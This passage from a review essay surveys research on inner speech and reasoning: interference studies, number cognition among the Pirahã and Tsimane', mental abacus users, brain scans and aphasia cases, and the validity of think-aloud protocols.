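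Experimenters haven't agreed on what people should repeat to block inner speech, or how. De Livio and colleagues looked at 147 studies from the past decade, in which people repeated a syllable such as "la", a word such as "December", a number such as 753, or nonsense such as "BABATAKA". They did it aloud, in a whisper, by moving their lips, or in their heads, where nobody can check whether they are doing it. Some studies set a rhythm and others didn't, and most gave no reason for their choices. De Livio and colleagues suspect that these choices matter, because a word like "Monday" might bring a meaning to mind when "ta" can't, and saying something twice a second takes more effort than saying it once. Few experiments have tested whether they do.

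Kean and colleagues' point about syllables applies less to shadowing, because someone who repeats a news broadcast has to hear and produce whole sentences. But a distraction that occupies language more thoroughly is also harder to match fairly with a wordless one. Frank and colleagues note that a clapped rhythm carries far less information than speech, and they found that musicians copied rhythms much more easily than other people did.

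The recordings from throat muscles also help, because they show inner speech during task switching when nobody has asked people to repeat anything. The interference experiments suggest that inner speech makes people better at the task, which the recordings don't show.

The two sides also disagree less than it seems. If someone keeps a running total in inner speech, keeping their mouth busy should disrupt it, whether or not the addition itself happens in words. Kean and colleagues accept that words can help with "offloading partial or intermediate products of internal computation". They add that Arabic digits and Venn diagrams can do the same, and that nobody knows whether language is any better at it. They reject the stronger claim that people reason in the words and grammar of a natural language, which most interference experiments were not designed to test.

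### Counting without number words

Number is a good subject for separating the role of storage from the role of language, because psychologists know a fair amount about what people can do with quantities without words. Infants and many animals can keep track of up to three or four separate objects and can estimate larger amounts, with an error that grows in proportion to the amount. Someone whose estimates are typically off by 15% will miss by less than one on a group of 4 and by nearly two on a group of 12. Neither ability is enough to tell 9 from 10 reliably.

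The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that they had only three number words, meaning roughly "one", "two" and "many". In his tests, they couldn't reliably lay out as many objects as they had seen, even when they could have paired the objects off one by one. Gordon concluded that without words for exact quantities, the Pirahã had no concept of them.

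Frank and colleagues retested Pirahã speakers and, in 2008, reported results that differed from Gordon's. The speakers used the word Gordon had translated as "one" for groups of several objects, so it is apparently a relative term, closer to "few". They could still match objects one to one, even for large groups. Doing this reliably requires understanding that two groups can be exactly equal. The speakers made errors when they had to remember the quantity.

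In 2012, Caleb Everett and Keren Madora disputed the 2008 finding that the Pirahã can match quantities one-to-one. In their retest, Pirahã speakers couldn't consistently match more than three objects. They also noted that Madora had earlier taught some number words in the village where the 2008 tests took place. If they are right, the 2008 results came from people with some training in number, and Gordon's stronger conclusion may still hold. Both teams agree that the Pirahã have trouble remembering exact quantities.

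Another challenge came from Butterworth and colleagues (2008), who tested Australian children aged 4 to 7 who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages in which people make little use of number words. The children did as well as English-speaking children at remembering, matching and adding small numbers. The researchers took this as evidence that language isn't the key to exact number. Frank and colleagues reply that the English-speaking children did too badly for the comparison to mean much. They solved fewer than half of problems like 3 + 1 and about a fifth of problems like 5 + 3. They had number words but weren't using them, so the study couldn't show what the words add.

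All these studies compare peoples who differ in much more than vocabulary. Pirahã adults don't go to school or handle money the way American students do, and either difference might affect the results. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided most of this problem by studying a single group, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, among whom some adults can count much higher than others. They gave 30 adults a simple matching task and estimated the point at which each person switched from exact to approximate matching. People were exact only as far as they could count. This is the best evidence that the words themselves matter, although Tsimane' adults who count higher have probably also had more practice with numbers.

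### Taking number words away from English speakers

If people use number words as a tool in the moment, English speakers who can't use them should perform like the Pirahã. Frank and colleagues (2012) tested this with 35 people from in and around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who repeated radio news aloud as they heard it while doing the tasks the Pirahã had done. The experimenter set out between 4 and 12 spools of thread, and the participant laid out a line of the same number of balloons. In the hardest version, the experimenter dropped the spools one at a time into an opaque cup, so nobody saw them all together. These are the percentages of trials each group got exactly right, with the Pirahã results taken from the 2008 study.

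| Where the spools were | Pirahã speakers | English speakers while shadowing |
|---|---|---|
| In a row parallel to the balloons | 96 | 91 |
| In the same row, broken into uneven groups | 89 | 97 |
| In a row running away from the participant | 39 | 86 |
| In a parallel row, then hidden | 43 | 84 |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 32 | 54 |

People can easily match a parallel row with or without number words. They put one balloon beside each spool and stop when the spools run out. They don't have to remember the quantity, because the spools stay on the table. With the cup, they had to rely on memory, and both groups did badly.

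Percentages alone can't show whether the English speakers were estimating or just counting poorly while distracted, so Frank and colleagues looked at how the errors changed with the number of spools. When people estimate, their typical error is a fixed share of the total. When they count carelessly, that share shrinks as the total grows, because random slips average out over a longer count. For example, if someone has a one in twenty chance of missing each spool, their counts will vary by about 11% of the total for 4 spools but only about 7% for 12. If a person uses a makeshift trick that breaks down on large groups, the error will grow faster than the total.

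With the cup, relative error did not grow with the number of spools in either group, as expected if people were estimating. The English speakers were off by 14% on average and the Pirahã by 21%. With the hidden row and the row running away from them, the English speakers' relative error did grow with the number of spools. They said afterward that they had grouped the spools in their minds, paired them off by eye, or occasionally counted despite the news broadcast. So they did better than the Pirahã on those tasks partly by using strategies that don't need fluent counting. They were also students and others around a selective university who had used exact numbers all their lives.

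This experiment didn't include a wordless distraction. Its flat relative error is also weak evidence that people were estimating, because it rests on a few noisy points. Frank and colleagues had the same problem with flat error in their next experiment, which tested 15 people with only the cup. People got 53% right when they shadowed speech throughout, little better (66%) when they shadowed only while the spools went into the cup, and 87% when they shadowed only while laying out the balloons. The relative error was flat even in this last condition, though people had been free to count the spools.

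The difference between 66% and 87% still shows that speaking does the most harm while a person is counting, when each new spool means replacing one number word with the next. Once they have reached "nine", they can remember that single word fairly easily, even while repeating the news.

A third experiment addressed both gaps. On each trial, 24 Stanford students had to remember either a string of consonants or a sequence of squares lighting up on a grid. Frank and colleagues had first adjusted the length of the sequences for each student so that remembering letters and remembering squares interfered equally with a search for an L among many Ts. The students then watched dots flash up one after another and tried to press the space bar the same number of times. They were right 86% of the time while remembering squares and 72% while remembering letters. Their relative error shrank as the number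 of dots grew when they were remembering squares, as it does when people count, but stayed flat when they were remembering letters, as it does when people estimate.

Here the control task was as hard as the verbal one for each participant, which largely answers one of Kean and colleagues' objections. Their other objection still applies, because remembering a string of consonants occupies memory for speech sounds but involves no grammar. It is much weaker for this task, though, because silent counting also consists of speech sounds in a fixed order. English speakers normally store an exact running total in words. When they can't, they estimate, using an ability they share with the Pirahã. Frank and colleagues conclude that number words add to this ability without changing or replacing it.

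### Calculating on an imagined abacus

People may need words for exact arithmetic only because they have learned no other notation for it. In parts of Asia, some children do learn another. They train for years on an abacus and then learn to calculate by picturing one. On the usual Japanese design, each column stands for one digit, with a single bead worth five above a bar and four beads worth one each below it. The number 47 is four low beads in the tens column and, in the ones column, the five-bead and two low beads. To add 6, the child takes away 4 and carries a ten. The picture now has a single five-bead in the tens column and three low beads in the ones column, which represents 53, and the child has not had to say "fifty-three" at any point.

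In *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner tested children in India who had learned to calculate with an imagined abacus. The children seemed to hold the abacus in visual memory as a set of columns, storing each column as one unit along with the arrangement of its beads. They could manage about three or four columns, roughly as many objects as people can usually hold in visual memory. Verbal interference had relatively little effect on the arithmetic of practiced abacus users, but it clearly hurt people who hadn't learned the method.

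The abacus results are strong evidence for the store claim, because the abacus users still had to keep a running total somewhere and were limited by the size of that store, as other people are. The results are equally strong evidence against the language claim for arithmetic, because the store held a picture of beads. The Pirahã results fit with this. They suggest that people need some exact notation to carry a large number through a series of steps, and that most people use spoken number words. An image of beads works as well, and written digits presumably would too.

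The abacus works, though, because it is a notation. Each bead has a fixed value, and following the rules for moving beads guarantees the right answer. When the English speakers tried to hold the spools in mind as loose visual groups, they had a picture but no such rules, and their errors grew with the size of the group.

The children also knew number words before they learned the abacus, and teachers explained the method to them in words. Kean and colleagues draw a general distinction that applies here, between using language to learn an idea and using it to think with that idea afterward. The abacus experiment shows that people can do exact calculation with little help from inner speech once they have learned how. It can't show whether anyone could learn this without language, and the Pirahã and Tsimane' findings give some reason to think it would be hard.

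## Reasoning in the brain scanner and after the loss of language

Repeating a syllable hardly disturbs how people process words and grammar, so researchers also use two more direct methods to test whether people reason in a natural language. They scan the brain areas that handle words and grammar while someone solves a problem, and they test people who have lost the use of those areas.

### Finding the language network

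The language network is a set of brain areas that, in most people, lie in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, report that these areas respond to language whether people hear it, read it or see it signed, and whether they are understanding or producing sentences. The researchers conclude that the network probably stores a person's knowledge of words and grammar. Separate areas nearby plan the movements of speech and recognize speech sounds, but don't respond to meaning.

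The network's position differs from person to person, so researchers locate it separately in each one. The person reads sentences and strings of made-up words, such as "blunker" and "stowlaf", in an MRI scanner, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. Reading either one involves seeing letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network. The researchers can then measure how those areas respond during a reasoning task.

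A response in the brain's language network doesn't prove that a task needs language. In a 2021 study that Fedorenko and colleagues cite, the network responded when healthy people judged pictures of events, though less than when they read descriptions of the same events. People with damage to the network did as well as healthy people on a similar picture task.

Studies of stroke patients have a different weakness. The language network lies close to areas that do other things, and a stroke can damage several of them at once. Patients with more damage will therefore probably have both worse language and worse reasoning, even if neither depends on the other. The same correlation would appear if people did reason in words, so it can't settle the question. But if someone has lost nearly all their language and still reasons well, that kind of reasoning doesn't require language. This is why neuroscientists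 generally learn more from a dissociation, in which one ability survives the loss of another, than from two abilities declining together.

### Three kinds of puzzle in the scanner

Kean and colleagues used both methods in their 2026 study. They scanned 29 adults from the Boston area, and 17 to 23 of them did each kind of puzzle.

The rule-finding puzzles test inductive reasoning, or working out a general rule from examples. People saw a short list of digits and the list it turned into. For instance, 5 7 became 7 5 7, and 6 8 became 8 6 8. One rule that fits is to copy the last number to the front, and people could test a guess on the next list. Other rules were to add 2 to every number or to delete repeats. After eight problems, the experimenters revealed the rule in a diagram and had people apply it to two more lists. Comparing the two stages separates finding a rule from applying it.

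The syllogisms test deductive reasoning, which means judging whether a conclusion follows from the premises. An easy one began "If the block is large, then it is not yellow", added that the block was large, and concluded that it was not yellow. The hard ones began with the same "if" sentence but then said that the block was yellow, and people had to judge whether it followed that the block was not large. Both kinds take about the same amount of reading, so if people deduce in words and grammar, the language network should be more active during the hard ones.

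In the pattern puzzles, which call for both kinds of reasoning, people saw four geometric designs and chose the one that didn't belong. In the easy version, three designs were the same simple shape, so people could spot the odd one out by eye.

This table gives the average response of the language network, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal. The last column shows how much more the network responded to the more demanding condition.

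| Comparison | People scanned | Response to the less demanding condition | Extra response to the more demanding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences rather than made-up words | 29 | 0.74 | 1.55 |
| Finding a rule rather than applying it | 17 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Hard rather than easy syllogisms | 23 | 1.94 | −0.04 |
| Hard rather than easy patterns | 17 | −0.22 | 0.15 |

The extra response to finding a rule was statistically reliable, but only about a sixth of the extra response to sentences. While people were looking for a rule, the language network responded less than it did to made-up words, which would be odd if they were working through the possibilities in English sentences. They may have occasionally put a rule into words, which would explain a small effect. The differences for syllogisms and patterns were too small to distinguish from chance.

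The syllogism result is harder to interpret, because the language network responded strongly to both easy and hard syllogisms, as expected when people have to read them. People were slower and less accurate on the hard ones, but the network didn't respond more, so other areas seem to have handled the extra difficulty. The comparison still can't rule out that the network contributes something to every deduction. The pattern puzzles don't have this problem, because people had nothing to read and the network hardly responded.

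Half the syllogisms used made-up words, as in "If the tep is ag". Such sentences normally produce a weaker response in the language network than ordinary ones, but here the response was just as strong. Kean and colleagues suspect that people treated both "block" and "tep" as placeholders, used the language network to extract the structure of the sentence, and then reasoned about that structure using another system.

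To see which areas did respond, Kean and colleagues also located the multiple demand network by having people keep track of either four or eight squares on a grid. The network's areas, in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, respond to many kinds of difficult task, and people with damage to them tend to get worse at solving new problems. The network responded more to finding a rule than to applying one, and more to hard patterns than to easy ones. Hard syllogisms didn't engage it more than easy ones, but a different set of frontal and parietal areas did respond to them.

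The grid task requires people to remember positions, so finding a rule seems to draw on areas that work harder when people have more to keep in mind. This supports the store claim only weakly, because the same areas respond to almost any kind of difficulty.

### Two men with severe aphasia

Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, with extensive damage to the left side of the brain, including much of the language network. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had trouble, for example, telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin", where either could have done it.

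The men did the rule-finding puzzles on paper. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Forty healthy people of similar age were tested on ten rules each, and neither man's score differed reliably from theirs. The pattern puzzles were part of a standard intelligence test in which the men chose the missing piece of a design. They got 25 and 26 out of 30, which put S.A. in roughly the top 1% for his age and G.S. in the top 4% for his.

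Michalowski adds in *Separating logic and language*, an MIT news article on the study, that the men could use gestures or a sketch to convey the rules they had found. G.S. drew one diagram for reversing the numbers and another for writing each number's position after it.

Kean and colleagues studied only two people. They explain that language loss this severe is rare, and that people with milder aphasia would tell them less because they might be reasoning with whatever language they had left. Even one person with almost no grammar who finds 39 of 40 rules shows that people can do this without grammar, but a sample of two can't establish how common such cases are. The men may also have been unusually good reasoners before their injuries.

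The two men couldn't take the syllogism test used in the scans because it was written in words. Kean and colleagues say the field still needs a purely deductive test without words. They studied only adults and make no claim about whether children need language to learn to reason.

S.A. may also have adapted, since he has taken part in research for more than three decades and has had a long time to find ways of reasoning without language. The people with little inner speech who kept track of their task by tapping their fingers may have adapted in the same way. On their own, the two men's results show only that someone can find rules without much language. The scans suggest that healthy people, who have had no reason to adapt, don't rely much on language for this either.

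### Arithmetic, computer code and other people's minds

Fedorenko and colleagues collected about two decades of evidence that many kinds of thinking besides logic can survive severe aphasia. Some people with the condition can do arithmetic and algebra, plan, work out what caused an event, and recognize that another person has a false belief. Some can also find their way around, which counts against the idea that people need language to combine different kinds of spatial information, an idea based on the experiments in the room with one colored wall.

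Scans of healthy people also suggest that some reasoning does not depend on language. Monti and colleagues, in *Thought Beyond Language*, found that algebra engaged areas in both parietal lobes that other studies had linked to judging quantities, but not the areas that handle grammar. Algebra is a demanding test of the idea that people reason in language because it has something like a grammar, in which the order and grouping of symbols determine what an expression means. Other studies found that reading computer code mostly engages the multiple demand network, and that thinking about what someone else believes engages another network, which responds little to language or to other difficult tasks.

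Fedorenko and colleagues describe the language network as "largely 'silent'" during every kind of thinking tested so far. The network did respond in the study of event pictures, which is a partial exception. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that researchers may still find a kind of thinking that needs the network, but say that no one has found one yet.

People can also have fluent language when their thinking is impaired. Some people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have an intellectual disability but close to typical language. Schizophrenia can disrupt reasoning and leave grammar intact, and some people with brain damage speak normally but struggle to solve problems. So language isn't enough for good reasoning, and the aphasia cases show that it isn't always necessary. Alone, these cases are weaker evidence against reasoning in words than the aphasia cases, because someone with poor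 memory or attention could reason in words and still do it badly.

Language could matter most in childhood. Some deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign grow up for years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this harms many aspects of their thinking and delays some kinds of reasoning, but that they can still learn mathematics and work out chains of cause and effect. Scans suggest that the language network is separate from the reasoning areas by about the age of four. Most children have been talking for years by then, so these scans can't show whether language helped to build the reasoning areas.

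Studies of infants have not settled whether children need language to reason. Kean and colleagues note that some researchers think babies can already reason that if it's one of two things and not the first, it must be the second. Others have seen children fail simple tests of this up to the age of two and a half. Those failures could mean that children need some language first, or only that small children struggle to pay attention to a complicated experiment. The finding that Tsimane' adults could match exact numbers only as far as they could count remains some of the better evidence that people need words to acquire certain ideas.

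### Patients who reason worse

Many people with aphasia do badly on nonverbal tests. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a review of patients with brain damage, separates the nonverbal tasks that aphasia impairs from those it doesn't. In three studies published between 2005 and 2015, Baldo and colleagues found that people whose language was worse after brain damage also tended to be worse at problem-solving and reasoning. They took this as a sign that reasoning draws on language. Kean and colleagues reply that damage often extends from language areas into neighboring ones, which would produce the same correlation.

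S.A. and G.S. are counterexamples to the claim that reasoning requires language, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that language helps. If words made reasoning somewhat easier, people with aphasia would do worse on average, while a few able people would still do well. The results would look much the same if strokes tended to damage brain areas near those used for language.

Peter Langland-Hassan's group has tried to test more directly whether language helps. In *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* (2015), Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues checked that their patients had trouble with inner speech as well as with talking by having them judge silently whether the names of two pictures rhyme. People with aphasia did very badly. The check matters because some inner speech may survive when speaking aloud is impaired, according to *The multifaceted nature of inner speech*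 (2025), a review of 83 studies.

Langland-Hassan, Gauker and colleagues (2017), in *Metacognitive deficits in categorization tasks in a population with impaired inner speech*, then gave nine people with aphasia and eleven healthy people a picture-sorting game. Players matched objects by how they look, by where people find them together, or by a category that can't be inferred from either. The people with aphasia sorted as well as the others, but when the match depended on such a category, they were less reliable at judging whether their answers were right. Inner speech may therefore help people check an answer more than it helps them reach one. The result is preliminary because the study had only nine patients.

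A larger experiment had mixed results. In *Assessing Abstract Thought and its Relation to Language*, Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues compared 20 people with aphasia and 20 healthy people on 80 sets of pictures. In each set, people chose which of four pictures went best with a fifth. Some matches were easy, such as a subway tunnel with a subway train. Others were more abstract, such as leather with milk rather than orange juice, cola or wine, because leather and milk both come from cows.

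The people with aphasia were right 67% of the time and the healthy people 82%, while guessing would give 25%. Everyone slowed down as the sets became more abstract, and the people with aphasia slowed about twice as much. But the gap in accuracy stayed about the same, when it should have widened if language helps with abstract thought. Patients who scored better on language tests weren't reliably more accurate.

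Langland-Hassan and colleagues think the slowing gives some support to the idea that language helps people think abstractly. But the abstract sets were also harder, and a stroke may slow people more on hard tasks of any kind. To address this, they measured the sets' difficulty by how often healthy people got them right, and found that abstractness lowered the patients' accuracy more than difficulty would explain. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the analysis concerned accuracy, and the patients' extra trouble with abstract sets had shown up in their speed.

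Langland-Hassan and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer. Patients who were worse at naming things took longer to rate their confidence. The researchers suggest that people can tell they have found the right match when a word such as "cow" comes to mind, so someone who can't find the word is less sure. This fits the results of the earlier sorting game, but the explanation is tentative. Patients' memory scores predicted the delay just as well as their naming scores, and the researchers compared many pairs of measures without correcting for chance correlations.

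These patients also differ from S.A. and G.S. in still having a good deal of language to reason with, because the researchers chose people who could understand spoken instructions but had difficulty producing language. Their test results are therefore weak evidence about whether people need language for abstract thought. They are more relevant to whether losing some language makes such thought slower or harder to check, and the evidence on that is suggestive but limited.

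The causation could also run the other way. Fama, McCall and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence from aphasia suggests a bidirectional relationship*, link inner speech to executive function, the abilities people use to direct their own thinking and behavior. If each affects the other, some patients may have poor inner speech partly because they struggle to plan and stay on task.

### Whether language is for thinking or for talking

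Some linguists and philosophers, most famously Noam Chomsky, think that language is primarily an instrument of thought that people later used in conversation. One of Chomsky's arguments is that a system designed for communication would avoid ambiguity, but language is full of it. Many words have several meanings, and a sentence like "I saw the man with the telescope" has two structures.

Fedorenko and colleagues think ambiguity is evidence against the idea that language is built for thinking. People's own thoughts don't seem ambiguous to them, so a language built for thinking shouldn't be ambiguous either. For example, the person who says the sentence about the telescope knows who had it. Ambiguity makes sense in conversation, because listeners can usually tell from the context what a speaker means, and speakers can then reuse short, easy words. They add that someone once constructed a language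 without ambiguity, but it was too complicated for people to learn.

Fedorenko and colleagues find other signs that languages suit communication. Common words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort. Languages also tend to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. These patterns are good evidence that communication has shaped languages, but they don't show that people never use language to think. Fedorenko and colleagues say that the two proposals, that language serves communication and that it serves thought, are not mutually exclusive.

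The linguist Jeffrey Watumull, who has written with Chomsky, replied to them in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* (2024). He argues that language creates thoughts and that people mostly use it to talk to themselves. He compares language to art, which people can use to communicate although that isn't its purpose.

Watumull's main objection to the brain evidence relies on Chomsky's distinction between competence, a person's knowledge of their language, and performance, their use of it. Some people know a language perfectly well but can't read it. In the same way, Watumull says, aphasia tests and scans of the language network show what people can use, not what they know, so their knowledge of language could still be structuring every thought.

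This objection works better against some tests than others. If S.A. and G.S. had only lost the ability to speak, they might well have kept their grammar, but they also did badly at understanding grammar in both speech and writing. Their knowledge could still be intact but inaccessible, though it would then have to be inaccessible for every use of language yet available for finding rules. Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that the language network stores this knowledge, since it responds similarly to speech, writing and signing.

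Watumull also says that some people's reports of having no inner voice don't justify concluding that thought is wordless. He illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Karl Popper, whose own manuscripts were full of corrections. Popper once saw a manuscript by Bertrand Russell that went on for pages without one, and guessed that Russell had rejected just as many wordings in his head, quickly and perhaps unconsciously. The objection is fair, and it applies to most of the evidence from beepers and questionnaires. But the scans don't depend on anyone's report of their inner voice, and unconscious sentences should still engage the areas that process sentences.

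Fedorenko and colleagues briefly define both "language" and "thought", though another of Watumull's complaints is that they don't. They use "language" to mean what lets people produce and understand meaningful sequences of words, and "thought" to mean knowledge of the world and the ability to reason with it. Watumull defines language much more broadly, as an abstract procedure for combining symbols, such as words, musical notes or numbers, into larger structures. Under his definition, someone who solves an equation without thinking of any words is still using language.

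This removes much of the disagreement. Kean and colleagues accept that people may think in a structured system of symbols. One of the candidates they find most promising is a descendant of Fodor's mental language, in which thoughts are like small computer programs that handle probabilities. Other candidates are mental pictures of the situation and templates drawn from past experience. Their experiments can't decide between these candidates, but they do count against the narrower idea behind the language claim, that the system is a language people speak, such as English or Japanese.

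Kean and colleagues also suggest why people might not use a natural language for logic. Someone who says "Every student read a book" might mean one book they all read, or a different book for each student. A speaker can leave this vague, but a person deducing something from the sentence has to settle which it is. Kean also told Michalowski that language comes one word at a time, while reaching a logical conclusion can mean weighing several pieces of information in a less linear way.

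### What a quiet language network leaves open

Even if people don't reason in sentences, they might still use words to keep track of their progress. Kean and colleagues accept that words can hold partial results, as digits and diagrams can. Fedorenko and colleagues give the example of seeing nine objects and remembering only "nine", which is much easier than remembering the whole scene. The digit 9 would work as well, and arithmetic with digits doesn't engage the language network.

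The scans could easily miss this use of words. Someone who holds the 4 from a multiplication by silently repeating "four" mainly needs the sound of the word, and the areas that plan and recognize speech sounds aren't part of the language network, so that network could stay quiet during inner speech. The 2025 review of inner speech reports that part of the left frontal lobe responds strongly when a task calls for inner speech, but that region contains both a speech-planning area and part of the language network, so it's hard to tell which is responding. Kean and colleagues add that a scanner might miss brief activity in the language network itself, and that electrodes inside the skull might pick it up.

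People also had little to store while solving the puzzles. The lists had at most five digits, the syllogisms had three short sentences, and the four designs in a pattern puzzle appeared together. None required a long chain of steps in which each result is used in the next, as in multiplying two four-digit numbers without paper. So the experiments are strong evidence against the language claim for short logic problems, but they hardly test the store claim, which the interference studies tested more directly.

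The readability claim gets less attention in this research, but G.S.'s drawings are relevant to it. He could hardly put a sentence together, yet the experimenters could see from his sketch of a reversed list that he had found the rule. His thinking was partly readable without being verbal, although the sketch didn't show how he had found the rule.

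## What thinking aloud reveals and whether it changes performance

In a think-aloud study, people say whatever comes to mind as they solve a problem, and psychologists analyze the transcript, called a think-aloud protocol, to learn how they reached their answers. Such protocols helped Allen Newell and Herbert Simon build some of the first computer models of human problem solving, around 1960. These protocols are also the closest human counterpart to a language model's chain of thought. They can mislead if talking changes how people think, or if people leave out or misreport what they were thinking.

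### What people are able to report

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists dismissed people's accounts of their own thinking as introspection, too unreliable to count as evidence. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that speech is behavior like any other, and that researchers should try to explain it as they would reaction times or eye movements. Psychologists who record speech need a theory of how people come to say what they say, just as physicists who weigh something need at least a rough theory of how the balance works.

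Their theory centers on short-term memory, now usually called working memory, which they suggest holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. People can directly report only what is in short-term memory when they speak. Some of its contents pass into long-term memory, and people can sometimes retrieve them later. People can guess at a step that never entered short-term memory, but they can't report it.

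Ericsson and Simon give the example of someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head. The person might start with 7 times 45. Seven 5s are 35, so they keep the 5 and carry the 3. Seven 4s are 28, and adding the 3 makes 31, which gives 315. They then add 10 times 45, or 450, to get 765. The carried 3 and the 315 both have to stay in working memory for a while, so someone thinking aloud could mention either.

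By contrast, most adults add 3 and 4 by retrieving the answer from long-term memory. The 3, the 4 and the 7 may all be in working memory, but there is no intermediate result to report. Ericsson and Simon think working memory keeps track only of steps in thinking that last at least a second or two. People can recognize a familiar face in less than a tenth of a second, and they can say who it is but not how they knew.

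In this account, how much talking interferes with thinking depends on what people have to do to a thought before they can voice it. At Level 1, the thought is already in words, as when someone says "carry the three" aloud instead of silently. Saying it aloud should neither slow people down nor change what they think. At Level 2, people have to put the thought into words, such as when describing a mental picture. That takes some effort, so they may work more slowly and leave things out, but they should still go through the same steps.

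Level 3 covers requests that make people think about something extra. Drivers asked to report every traffic hazard must keep checking whether what they see counts as one, and people asked to explain a move in a puzzle must come up with a reason. Ericsson and Simon predict that these requests will change the course of people's thinking. A well-run think-aloud study therefore asks people only to say what they are thinking, and reminds them to keep talking if they fall silent.

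### How practice hides the steps

Ericsson and Simon compare a practiced skill to compiled computer code. A computer can interpret a program, reading and carrying out one instruction at a time and keeping the results as it goes, or it can run a version that a compiler has translated in full beforehand. The compiled version typically runs about ten times faster, but it is harder to change and keeps fewer intermediate results. Practice changes a skill in a similar way. A learner can report each step, while an expert does the steps without storing their results in working memory and so can report only the outcome.

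In a 1966 experiment by Dean and Martin, people learned pairs of items, and most reported remembering some pairs through a linking item they had learned earlier. People who practiced for ten more rounds mentioned such links less often. Chess grandmasters also often don't mention what in a position led them straight to a move.

A protocol shows less of a person's thinking as they get better at the task, which is a problem for the readability claim and also makes it harder to compare people. If a beginner talks through a sum and an expert just gives the answer, the expert may be doing the same steps faster or may have stopped needing some of them, and we can't tell which from the transcripts.

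### Whether talking changes the thinking

The best way to test whether talking changes people's thinking is to compare people who think aloud with people who do the same task in silence. In a 1973 study by Karpf, people saw pairs of letters that differed in features such as size, color and shape, and had to work out which feature mattered. The 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. Ericsson and Simon would expect this result at Level 2, since people had to find words for what they saw.

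People with equal scores may have thought in different ways, because different routes can lead to the same answer. Newell and Simon compared the steps taken by seven people who searched aloud for proofs in logic with those of 64 people elsewhere who had worked silently on the same two problems. Both groups tried much the same steps, including the dead ends, about equally often.

Ericsson's own work with a sliding-tile puzzle fits the theory less well. People who thought aloud made more moves on the first several puzzles than people who worked silently, possibly because the silent group planned further ahead. The silent group also had to type each move into a computer, which may have made them more careful, so Ericsson and Simon couldn't tell what caused the difference.

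Asking people for reasons does change their performance. In a 1962 experiment, Gagné and Smith used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. People who had to give a reason for each move found shorter solutions, and later did much better on a harder version. In a 1971 follow-up, Wilder and Harvey told some people to state their reasons silently. These people did as well as those who spoke, so the benefit came from having to find reasons.

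In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 people. They found that simply thinking aloud had an effect on performance of r = −.03, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. For a puzzle that half of people solve, that would mean about three fewer solutions per hundred attempts. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved performance on average, and all kinds of reporting tended to slow people down. Ericsson and Simon had predicted this pattern, so Ericsson was not a neutral judge of it.

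Thinking aloud could help performance on some tasks and harm it on others even if its average effect is close to zero. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had already found both effects in *The validity of verbal protocols*. They gave 24 students four tasks, and each student thought aloud on one and worked silently on another. This table shows how thinking aloud affected accuracy and the typical time students took to reach a correct answer.

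| Task | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Seconds, silent | Seconds, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging five letters into a word | No reliable change | 14.2 | 20.4 |
| Choosing the better of two gambles | 20 percentage points higher | 33.8 | 41.2 |
| Completing a pattern of shapes (Raven's matrices) | No reliable change | 35.8 | 38.4 |
| Adding three three-digit numbers | 14 percentage points lower | 14.8 | 15.9 |

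The drop in addition isn't very surprising. Ericsson and Simon themselves had warned by 1984 that talking could disrupt tasks that put a heavy load on working memory. The students had to add the columns from right to left without going back, so they needed to remember the digits they had already worked out, and could forget them while thinking of something to say.

The improvement on the gambles is harder for the theory to explain. In one problem, students chose between a 32% chance of winning $6.90 and a 54% chance of winning $4.30. The careful way to compare them is to multiply, which gives average winnings of $2.21 and $2.32. Numbers are easy to say aloud, so under the theory, talking should at most have slowed the students down. Russo and colleagues suggest that people take fewer shortcuts when someone will hear their mistakes, though they call this speculation. The idea gets some support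 from a follow-up to the Tower of Hanoi experiment, in which people did better on the training puzzle when the experimenter was in the room, whether or not they were talking.

Each accuracy figure in Russo and colleagues' study comes from only six students, and no student did the same task both aloud and silently, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the study shows that researchers can't be sure from theory alone that talking is harmless, and Russo and colleagues recommend always including a silent group.

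Older adults are another exception. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, found in two experiments that they scored much higher on Raven's matrices when they thought aloud, even though they weren't told to explain their thinking. The gains were 0.73 and 0.92 standard deviations, and the smaller is about 11 points on an IQ scale. They didn't improve on the other tasks. The experiments were small, with 30 older adults in the second, but the gain appeared in both.

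Talking might help with these puzzles by making people name details they would otherwise miss. In 1972, Sokolov recorded electrical activity in people's speech muscles while they worked silently on Raven's matrices, and found more activity on harder puzzles. People seemed to solve the easy ones by eye and to use words for some features of the difficult ones. This fits Fernyhough's view that people rely more on expanded inner speech when thinking gets difficult, although muscle activity can't show whether they were using full sentences. Words are evidently not essential, since two men with severe aphasia studied by Kean and colleagues did very well on a test of this kind.

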